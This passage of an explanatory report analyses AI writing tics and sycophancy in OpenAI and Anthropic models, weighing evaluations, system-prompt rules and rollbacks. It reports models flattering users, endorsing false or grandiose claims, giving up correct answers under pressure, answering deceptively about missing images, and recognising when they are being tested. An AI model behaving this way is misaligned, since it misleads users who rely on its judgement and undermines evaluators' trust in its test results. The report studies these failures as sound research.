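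OpenAI's models did later use fewer em dashes by default. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's newest model, used 1.43. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. Freeburg did not test any OpenAI model released between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so the counts do not show which release brought the drop.

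In another experiment, Freeburg gave four models increasingly specific instructions. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words. The "plain prose" instruction banned headings, lists and bold text but did not mention dashes.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Plain prose | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
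| Plain prose and no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used about a third as many as it did by default, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used none. Altman's announcement concerned this ability to follow the instruction, which is separate from the default rate, since Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes when it wasn't told to avoid them. GPT-5.4's default rate was 1.43 in one experiment and 0.75 in the other, which shows how much the figures vary with only ten essays per model. Its difference from GPT-4.1 is far larger than that variation.

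Freeburg argues that the em dash is a remnant of Markdown, the symbols programmers use to format headings and lists. On this account, models learn from Markdown to break text into separate units, and they keep using the dash when they have to write ordinary paragraphs. GPT-4.1 fits this theory, since it kept about 70% of its dashes under the plain-prose instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped almost all of its dashes, and Freeburg attributes the difference to post-training. The direct evidence from training is thin, though. The base version of a Llama model produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained version produced none. Other writers attribute the habit to nineteenth-century books in the training data, or to raters who associate the dash with educated prose. Freeburg also cites a post by Altman acknowledging that OpenAI had adjusted the rate in response to users' preferences.

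None of these explanations links the em dash to sycophancy, over-refusal or any other way of treating the user. Replacing a dash with a comma or a full stop normally leaves the claim unchanged. Using fewer dashes completely solves the problem for readers who dislike them, but it also removes a clue for readers who used them to recognise machine-written text, and the rest of the prose stays the same.

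That clue was still present in published writing in early 2026. Brewster (2026) counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from the newsletter platform Substack and found that the average had risen from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five. On web pages sampled for Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, the em dash rate rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2025 to 11.2 a year later. Over the same period, the rate for a group of typical AI words, including "delve", rose only from 24.8 to 26.0.

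The rise may have slowed in medical research. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the discussion sections of papers on medRxiv, a site for research that has not yet been peer reviewed. The share with at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Acknowledgements and data statements, which authors are less likely to polish with a chatbot, showed almost no increase.

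Published text reflects how many people use chatbots, which models they choose and how they edit the results. It can also lag behind a new release by months. So the continuing rise on the web is compatible with the lower default that Freeburg measured in GPT-5.4.

### "Genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward"

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noted that Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the rule for Opus 4.7 in April. Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused the words.

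The rule returned in September with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison's comparison of the prompts and Breunig's, in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), both list it as an addition, so the Fable 5 prompt did not contain it. Breunig calls it a "hot fix", a quick correction to a product already in use. He suggests that the overuse of "honestly" was either hard to train out or reported too late in the model's development.

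This history shows that the lack of a rule against a habit is poor evidence that the model has lost it. Anthropic had no such rule for Fable 5 but added one for the next version. Willison may still be right about Opus 4.7, since training could have removed the habit from Opus but not from Fable. Neither the prompts nor the two comparisons include word counts that would settle the question.

The new version of the rule also included a reason. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude is honest by default and can state its point directly, whereas these words "come off as disingenuous". On that view, the words make an honest model sound insincere, so removing them corrects a misleading impression, and the model's honesty does not need to change.

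A sceptical user might take "honestly" as a sign of a worse habit, such as presenting weak claims with unearned confidence. If Claude tells a user, "Honestly, this is the strongest business plan I've seen," and the plan is poor, deleting "honestly" leaves the sycophantic praise intact. A researcher could test whether the word goes with such behaviour by comparing the accuracy of similar claims with and without it, and then check whether unsupported claims became less common after the ban. Without such a test, the ban is evidence only of a change in wording.

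Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 also contains a broader instruction that every word in a response should add something, with a warning that clichés usually do not. This covers filler in general, including words that aren't on any list. Elsewhere, the prompt uses one of its own banned words in an instruction to acknowledge a person's bad experience with mental-health care "proportionately and genuinely".

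### "Load-bearing" and other new favourites

By the summer of 2026, programmers were complaining about other words in Claude's writing. Claude described essential parts of a program or an argument as "load-bearing" and called the boundary between two parts of a program a "seam". Software engineers had used "seam" in a similar sense for about twenty years, but few had seen it so often. Users of OpenAI's models also complained, for example about the word "unusually" and about mentions of goblins and similar creatures.

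A public tracker appeared to show how far such language had spread. It sorts descriptions of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) into eight groups by vocabulary. Gruber (2026) reported that one group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by mid-2026. Words associated with Claude, such as "load-bearing", are typical of this group.

The 45% measures the spread of a cluster of vocabulary, not how much Claude wrote. The tracker's author says that tracking Claude itself would require descriptions labelled by who or what wrote them. An attempt to link the groups to model release dates gave no convincing result. The method also assigns every description to one of the eight groups, so text from another model, or from a person who has picked up the style, can fall into the same group. The figures are good evidence that the language of pull requests changed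 quickly, but much weaker evidence of why it changed.

These new favourites did not necessarily replace "delve". People associated "delve" mainly with ChatGPT and "load-bearing" mainly with Claude, and no experiment has shown that suppressing one word makes a model adopt another. A simpler explanation is that each round of post-training produces its own favourites. If training continues to reward prose that sounds expert, removing one expert-sounding word leaves plenty of others.

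A count based on a fixed list of words will miss this turnover. Lee avoided the problem by looking for new favourites each year. For each word, Lee calculated

excess = share of abstracts containing the word − share expected from the trend before 2023.

The Korean verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, 16.1 percentage points more than the expected 5.3%. If language models account for all the extra uses, they helped to write at least 16.1% of the abstracts. Lee then used half of the journals to select a set of such words and measured their use in the other half. This raised the minimum to 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. Over the same period, the words favoured in 2024 became less common, so anyone who counted only those words could have concluded that authors were giving up chatbots.

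The estimate of 33.0% depends on what counts as style. When Lee kept only words that three AI annotators all classed as style rather than subject matter, the estimate fell to 14.7%. Authors may also have started using some of the words themselves, which would make the true share even lower.

Developers could find newly overused words before users do. Juzek and Ward's comparison of a model before and after post-training doesn't require a list of suspect words, and a company can run it on every new release. The method does produce some false alarms, such as "radar", which it flagged because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

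Finding the words would not by itself fix what many programmers disliked about them. Some complained less about repetition than about explanations they could not follow, which is a problem of behaviour rather than vocabulary. Suppose Claude writes, "The retry wrapper is load-bearing at the seam between the two services." If "load-bearing" and "seam" were banned, it might write, "The retry wrapper is essential at the boundary between the two services", which is hardly more informative. A useful explanation would be, "Without the retry wrapper, a dropped connection between the two services loses the customer's order." A developer could test for this improvement by asking programmers who have read only the explanation what would happen if they removed the wrapper.

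## Flattery in GPT-4o and the models that replaced it

In late April 2025, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4o, then the default model, had begun to lavish praise on them after an update. They objected to how the model treated them, whereas people who mocked "delve" or the em dash were mostly complaining about style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Flattery like this can take any wording, so OpenAI could not have removed it by banning a phrase.

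According to OpenAI, the update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A model can do all of this without giving up a correct answer when a user disputes it. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode include no measurement of how often GPT-4o gave up correct answers.

### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its second account, dated 2 May, OpenAI gave an early assessment that the changes together might have tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change, the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, weakened the main reward signal. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that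 it did so broadly.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations fit together because people usually rate an answer soon after reading it, long before they find out whether the business it praised will fail. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

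Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tried a handful of them on users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH went through four kinds of check before its release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
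| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| Trial with some users (A/B test) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly off |

OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings during training, then used the same kind of rating in the user trial as one measure of whether the new version was better. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both. A good trial result could therefore show that people liked HH without being evidence that HH wasn't sycophantic.

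Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language.

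OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results of its user trials. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot and models that mirror the user, but had not made this research part of its launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

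### What the rollback restored

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained in use. So anyone who noticed a difference that week was comparing two versions of the model that also had different instructions.

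OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback could undo whatever HH had added, but it left in place any sycophancy that GG had introduced.

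Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a sycophancy score for HH or GG, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. During that spring and summer, the chatbot told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. If the model would have rejected the formula when asked neutrally, this was sycophantic agreement with serious consequences. These cases do not show how often the problem occurred, and the article does not link each one to a version of the model, but they suggest that the problem was not confined to the few days when HH was in use.

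Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) just after the rollback expected only small improvements from targeted fixes. They thought a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI later took a similar view of its first measure, a change to the system prompt, writing that such prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does.

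### Retraining in GPT-5

In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It then compared the new models with the most recent version of GPT-4o. In the table, GPT-5 main is the fast model that handles most questions, and GPT-5 thinking reasons at length before answering.

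| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in live traffic, free users | Baseline | −69% | Not reported |
| Change in live traffic, paid users | Baseline | −75% | Not reported |

For the offline test, OpenAI gave every model the same set of messages, which resembled real traffic and were likely to provoke a bad answer. GPT-5 main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. For the live test, OpenAI measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers from early user trials. This sample includes whatever people actually ask, but the two models were answering different conversations. The two methods have different weaknesses and gave similar results, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of the chosen prompts.

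The results still depend on what the grader counted as sycophancy. OpenAI did not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and testing. If it did, GPT-5 could have improved partly by learning to avoid whatever that method penalised, including mere wording.

In an invented example, a grader flags 145 of 1,000 GPT-4o answers, 115 for gushing praise and 30 for endorsing a false claim. Retraining then removes 93 of the cases of praise and none of the false endorsements. The grader now flags 52 answers, which matches the published fall from 0.145 to 0.052, but the model yields to mistaken users as often as before. OpenAI did not report separate scores for praise and agreement, so the real fall could just as easily have come mostly from less agreement.

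Other tests in the system card come closer to measuring whether a model goes along with a mistaken user. In one, OpenAI removed every image from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 thinking. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing key details, GPT-5 thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, up from 44% for o3.

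These are changes in what the models did, whatever phrases they used. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 thinking on similar tasks, including questions about missing images, so the largest gain may not carry over to other kinds of mistake. Questions about a chart the user forgot to attach also don't test how the model responds when a user argues with it. Both results are for the reasoning models, whereas most ChatGPT users had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 main.

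### The August 2025 warmth update

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. About a week after its release, OpenAI announced on X that it was making GPT-5 warmer because the model had seemed too formal. In the statement, which BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes, OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". It added, "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality."

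OpenAI had deliberately made openings like "Great question!" more frequent while reporting that the disposition behind them had stayed the same. This was the reverse of a cosmetic fix, which removes the phrase and leaves the behaviour. In the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now "leaking into responses" that had not contained it before. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, banned such openings.

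Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The difference is whether the praise is deserved. A model that says "good question" to good and bad questions alike has a verbal tic, and its praise of the bad ones is sycophantic. OpenAI could have tested for this by having people rate the questions without seeing the answers, then checking how often each version of GPT-5 complimented the good questions and the bad ones.

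It would take a separate test to show whether the warmer version also gave in more easily. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after a user objects, from progressive sycophancy, in which it abandons a wrong answer for the correct one. To provoke the regressive kind, the researchers had a language model invent a wrong answer and a convincing argument for it, including a made-up academic paper. For the progressive kind, they used similarly fabricated support for the right answer.

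Both measures are necessary because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect regressive score. The table gives invented results for GPT-5 before the warmth update and for three versions that might have followed it.

| Version | Opens with a compliment | Gives up a correct answer | Accepts a valid correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Warmer in wording only | 30% | 10% | 80% |
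| Warmer and more yielding | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Warmer and less discerning | 30% | 20% | 80% |

If OpenAI's statement was right, the second row is the nearest match. In the third row, the model accepts more objections, both good and bad, but distinguishes between them as well as before. With valid corrections in place of dangerous prompts and mistaken corrections in place of safe ones, the formula used earlier for refusals gives d′ = 2.12 before and after. In the last row, d′ drops to 1.68. Counting compliments would not distinguish these versions.

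The test would also need to be large enough to support a finding of "no rise". With 200 objections to correct answers per version, a standard comparison would miss an increase from 10% to 15% about two times in three. Ruling out an increase of more than 2 percentage points would take about 2,800 objections per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Giving both versions the same questions could reduce that number.

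OpenAI's statement did not describe the test, its size or its results. The company may well have run a good one, since by then it had the sycophancy measures used for GPT-5. But the statement alone is weak evidence that the model's readiness to agree had stayed the same, and better evidence that OpenAI now checked for sycophancy when it changed the model's personality, a check it had not made in April.

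OpenAI published a comparison of the GPT-5 version dated 15 August, about when the warmth update came out, with one released on 3 October. Before the October release, the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve answers to people in distress. The comparison could show what changed between the two versions, but not what the warmth update had changed.

### Warmth and sycophancy in later models

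OpenAI soon came under more pressure to make ChatGPT friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo gave the goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November, and its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes the model as "warmer by default". The announcement shows how the old and new models answer the same messages. When a stressed user asks for relaxation tips, GPT-5 gives a list of exercises. GPT-5.1 Instant first reassures the user and then gives a similar list, so most of the difference is in tone.

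In another example, the content changes too. A user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that "most people probably didn't think that". The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 answers "no, they didn't" and adds that the others probably respected the user for powering through. Neither model could know what the people in the meeting thought, but the newer model's answer is more certain and includes an unsupported compliment. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate tone, but this one shows that a warmer style can come with stronger claims. Researchers have tested this link more broadly by training models to be warmer.

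OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's. It does include a test for emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on that test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant but better than the August one.

The 2026 system cards for two later default models also list tests of emotional reliance but no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, gives the share of messages that complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance as 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 96.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI judged the drop for GPT-5.5 Instant not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives figures of 96.1% and 96.5% for the two models that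 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI obtained these figures from long simulated conversations in which an AI system played a difficult user, so they reflect how a model behaves under sustained pressure. But a model can discourage dependence on itself and still accept a false claim about Python. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the safety overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had seven main points, none about sycophancy.

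*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a broader test that covers GPT-4o and several of its successors. It measures how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6.

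| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Later models behaved more as OpenAI intended, but these totals are a poor measure of sycophancy in particular. Each requirement has between two and three conversations on average. If a model went from always passing one requirement to always failing it, its total would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. Guo and Wolfe also used simple everyday situations, without the repeated pressure that might make a model give in. Part of the improvement was to be expected, since OpenAI had revised the Model Spec after training the older models.

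### Tests by outside researchers

Outside evaluations support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 behaves better than GPT-4o, at least with vulnerable users. In October 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated mental health crises, but still poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

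These evaluations assessed the model's advice, so a change of phrasing alone would not explain the results. But they covered a small, though important, part of its use. A model trained to recognise delusions might still agree with a student who insists on a wrong date or a programmer who misreads a bug.

*PARROT* (2025) tested factual pressure directly. GPT-4 adopted the false claims put to it 80.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 18.3%. GPT-4.1 did so 10.2% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.0%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same month as the flattering GPT-4o update, so the company could already train a model that mostly held to its answers under this kind of pressure. But GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-4o, so its score does not measure how easily HH or GG gave in.

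At least one OpenAI model still yielded to pressure in 2026. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, on questions about images. Across five kinds of pressure applied in a single message, its final answers were sycophantic 43.4% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 17.9% to 78.9% depending on the kind of pressure, and from 19.4% on questions about social stereotypes to 60.7% on medical images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate also varied with the kind of pressure, from 14.4% to 60.4%, so sycophancy was not limited to OpenAI's models.

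The 43.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini and the 10.2% for GPT-4.1 do not show that OpenAI's models got worse, because GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model that was answering questions about pictures, and the studies applied pressure differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each sycophancy benchmark has its own fixed settings for how many turns to use, what the objection says and whether the user names an answer. It also cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured rate. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on successive versions.

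OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 meets that requirement. The retraining probably did make ChatGPT less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Sycophancy fell by a large amount in live traffic as well as on fixed prompts, and outside evaluators found better behaviour in conversations where agreement could do serious harm. But OpenAI's score does not measure yielding to users separately, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from fewer compliments and how much from firmer answers.

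The case for the rollback is much weaker. It withdrew the most flattering version but restored one that Altman had also criticised, and OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the restored version stuck to correct answers any better. OpenAI's unexplained internal result is not enough to show whether the warmth update affected the model's judgement as well as adding compliments. If OpenAI has kept the old versions, it could settle all three questions by testing HH, GG and the versions of GPT-5 from before and after the August update with the same mistaken objections.

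## "You're absolutely right": agreement in Claude

In the summer of 2025, critics of Claude were mocking the phrase "You're absolutely right!", whereas critics of GPT-4o's flattery had no single expression to point to. Claude's phrase is more closely linked to sycophancy than "delve" or the em dash, because it is a claim that the user is correct, which is false if the user is mistaken.

### From bug report to running joke

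The GitHub user who asked Anthropic in July 2025 to retrain the model or delete the phrase was using Claude Code 1.0.51. *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything* gives the example from the report, in which the user typed "Yes please" and Claude answered "You're absolutely right!" This is a clear verbal tic, but it isn't sycophantic agreement, because the user had made no claim that could be right or wrong.

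In August the bug report reached Hacker News. In a copy of the discussion on the site frontpage, one programmer counted 12 uses of the phrase in a single recent conversation, and another wrote that the report was "absolutely right". A third pointed out that the first post from Claude's account on X was "You're absolutely right.", so Anthropic evidently knew about the habit and was willing to joke about it.

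Some of the comments described behaviour as well as wording. One user reported that Claude often used the phrase when accused of a mistake, even when its answer had been correct. Another presented Claude with a "clearly worse" version of an idea, got the same agreement, and stopped trusting it. A third asked whether a different approach might be better, wanting an opinion, but Claude told the user they were absolutely right and started rewriting the code.

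The first two users knew that Claude should have disagreed, so their exchanges were rough tests of sycophantic agreement. Their reports suggest that the phrase and the tendency occurred together in mid-2025, but, like other public complaints, they can't show how often.

Users also tried to remove the phrase themselves. In *How to stop cursor from saying "You're absolutely right"?*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that the phrase kept appearing despite a standing rule against it and direct requests to stop. Another user's model said "Right on!" instead, which anyone checking only for "absolutely right" would count as a success.

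### What the counter could show

In September 2025 a programmer made a website that displayed how often Claude Code had said "absolutely right", with a separate count, labelled "meh", for plain "right". *Claude said I'm absolutely right!* (yoavf, 2025) jokingly called the site "scientifically rigorous".

The program behind it, *Claude "Absolutely Right" Counter Script*, searches the saved logs of Claude Code sessions for two patterns. The first matches "You're absolutely right" and "You are absolutely right", and the second matches "You're right" and "You are right". No phrase can match both, because the second pattern doesn't allow "absolutely" before "right". The second pattern also matches "You're right to ask" and "You're right, but", which may introduce a disagreement.

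Suppose "absolutely right" becomes much rarer. The figures in the invented example below are agreeing replies per 1,000, and the last three rows are possible results of a new release.

| Version | "Absolutely right" | Plain "right" | Agreement in other words | All agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Drops "absolutely" | 10 | 90 | 20 | 120 |
| Switches to other phrases | 10 | 40 | 70 | 120 |
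| Agrees less often | 10 | 40 | 20 | 70 |

If Claude merely dropped "absolutely", the count for plain "right" would rise, so a steady count is evidence against that substitution. But the counter would give the same results whether Claude had switched to "Good catch" or "Right on!" or agreed less often.

The published code doesn't include the results. The counts of 5 and 12 in the script's instructions only illustrate the data format, and the 17 that early visitors saw on the site is a single reading. Even a series of daily counts would be hard to interpret, because each upload contains the date and the two counts but not the number of replies. The counts would rise on busy days even if Claude agreed at the same rate. All the logs also came from one person's projects.

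Anyone with old Claude Code logs could improve on the counts by dividing them by the number of replies and comparing the weeks before and after a new model's release. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, less than four weeks after yoavf created the project. A blogger wrote in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Review* (2025) that the phrase had not appeared so far. Another user found that the model was almost never sycophantic in its first answer but was sometimes more so later in a conversation, opening replies with phrases such as "You're right to push back there".

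These are anecdotes, and they concern different phrases. "You're right to push back" would count as plain "right", so the count for "absolutely right" could fall while the count for "right" held steady or rose. Whether the opening is sycophantic depends on what the user objected to. If Claude's first answer was wrong, it is an ordinary admission of error.

### The instruction not to praise the question

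Anthropic had acted against a related habit before the GitHub complaint. The rule against opening with praise in Opus 4.1's system prompt first appeared in the prompt for the Claude 4 models in May 2025. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) linked the rule to the trouble with ChatGPT a few weeks earlier.

The instruction's scope helps explain why users were complaining about "You're absolutely right!" two months later. The prompt containing it, like Anthropic's other published prompts, did not apply to Claude Code. The instruction also covers praise for what the user has said, while "You're absolutely right!" endorses the user's judgement, so a model could follow the instruction exactly and still use the phrase.

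Another line in the same prompt addressed the behaviour behind the phrase more directly. When a user says that Claude has made a mistake, Claude should think the issue through before acknowledging the correction, because users make errors too. A model that followed this line would stop accepting corrections automatically, however it phrased its agreement.

Drew Breunig read the no-flattery line as a hot fix, the term he later used for the ban on "genuinely". In his account, the problem with GPT-4o surfaced too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against similar behaviour, so the company put an instruction in the prompt. He expected such lines to disappear once training had dealt with the behaviour. He pointed to the previous prompt, for Claude 3.7, which contained short instructions for known weaknesses such as counting the letters in a word. Anthropic removed those instructions for Claude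 4, which could count the r's in "strawberry" without them.

Willison's results were more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 got "strawberry" right. But Anthropic had also removed an instruction for recognising altered versions of classic puzzles, and the model still struggled with these. Willison gave it a riddle in which a surgeon, described as the boy's father, says that he can't operate on his son. The model concluded that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the old instruction did not help. So Anthropic may remove a line because training has made it unnecessary, or because the line never worked well.

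According to *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, Anthropic removed the no-flattery line from the prompt for the Sonnet models in September 2025 and from the prompt for the Opus models in November, and had not restored it by April 2026. An AI agent wrote this analysis, and the person who published it had not verified most of the findings. The dates do match the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, as we would expect from Breunig's account.

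Anthropic was also reorganising its prompts at the time. The prompt for Sonnet 4.5 was the first to consist entirely of labelled sections, and the company cut other material from it, including passages on consciousness. Anthropic may have cut the no-flattery line as part of this reorganisation, so the timing alone doesn't show why it was removed. A stronger test is whether the models that lost the line were less sycophantic without it.

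Anthropic could run that test directly. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it compared the model's answers in its app with answers through the API without a system prompt. The safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The same comparison for flattery would show how much of the improvement came from the prompt and how much from training.

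### Anthropic's sycophancy scores

Anthropic's main measure of sycophancy is an automated audit that does not depend on a list of phrases. One Claude model talks to the model under test, often for dozens of exchanges. A separate model then grades the conversation, and people check some of the grades. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Petri 2.0, a public version of the tool, which scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 based on how often it occurs and how severe it is. Lower scores are better.

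Combining frequency and severity makes the score sensitive to wording. Suppose a model accepts a user's bad business plan with gushing praise in one conversation out of ten, and a later version accepts it just as often but with a calm "That should work". A grader might reasonably judge the calm version less severe, and the score would improve. Anthropic could separate the two effects by publishing the frequency on its own.

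The table brings together the comparisons that Anthropic has reported.

| Newer model | Compared with | Method | Sycophancy in the newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Automated audit | 70–85% lower |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Real conversations about relationships, continued by the model | About half |
| Opus 4.7 | Earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models | Petri 2.0 | Very similar |
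| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | System card assessment | "Markedly improved" |

The fall between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is the best evidence for Breunig's reading. Opus 4.5 came out the same month the no-flattery line was removed from the Opus prompt, and it scored far better than the model that had the line. Milder language may explain part of a drop that large, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

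The models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes five sycophancy evaluations, four generated synthetically and a smaller one written by hand. But Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that the model wrote, during a political sycophancy test its evaluators called clumsy, that they seemed to be checking whether it would "just validate whatever you say". In separate scenarios about replacing the model, the UK AI Security Institute found that 16.6% of the time Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated, compared with 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

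Anthropic tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affected Opus 4.5's behaviour. Its researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, then ran a set of sycophancy prompts. Suppressing several of these patterns made the model push back less clearly and forcefully against users who were convinced of something impossible. But suppressing some of the others improved its behaviour, and suppressing random patterns sometimes changed the scores by as much. Anthropic concluded that awareness of the test was unlikely to have had a severe effect on the result.

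So Claude probably became less sycophantic between Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 models. It is harder to establish whether its use of the phrase declined too, because the complaints and the counter concerned programming in Claude Code, while the audits used simulated conversations. Nobody has published both the frequency of the phrase and the rate of mistaken agreement for the same set of replies.

### What happened when users pushed back

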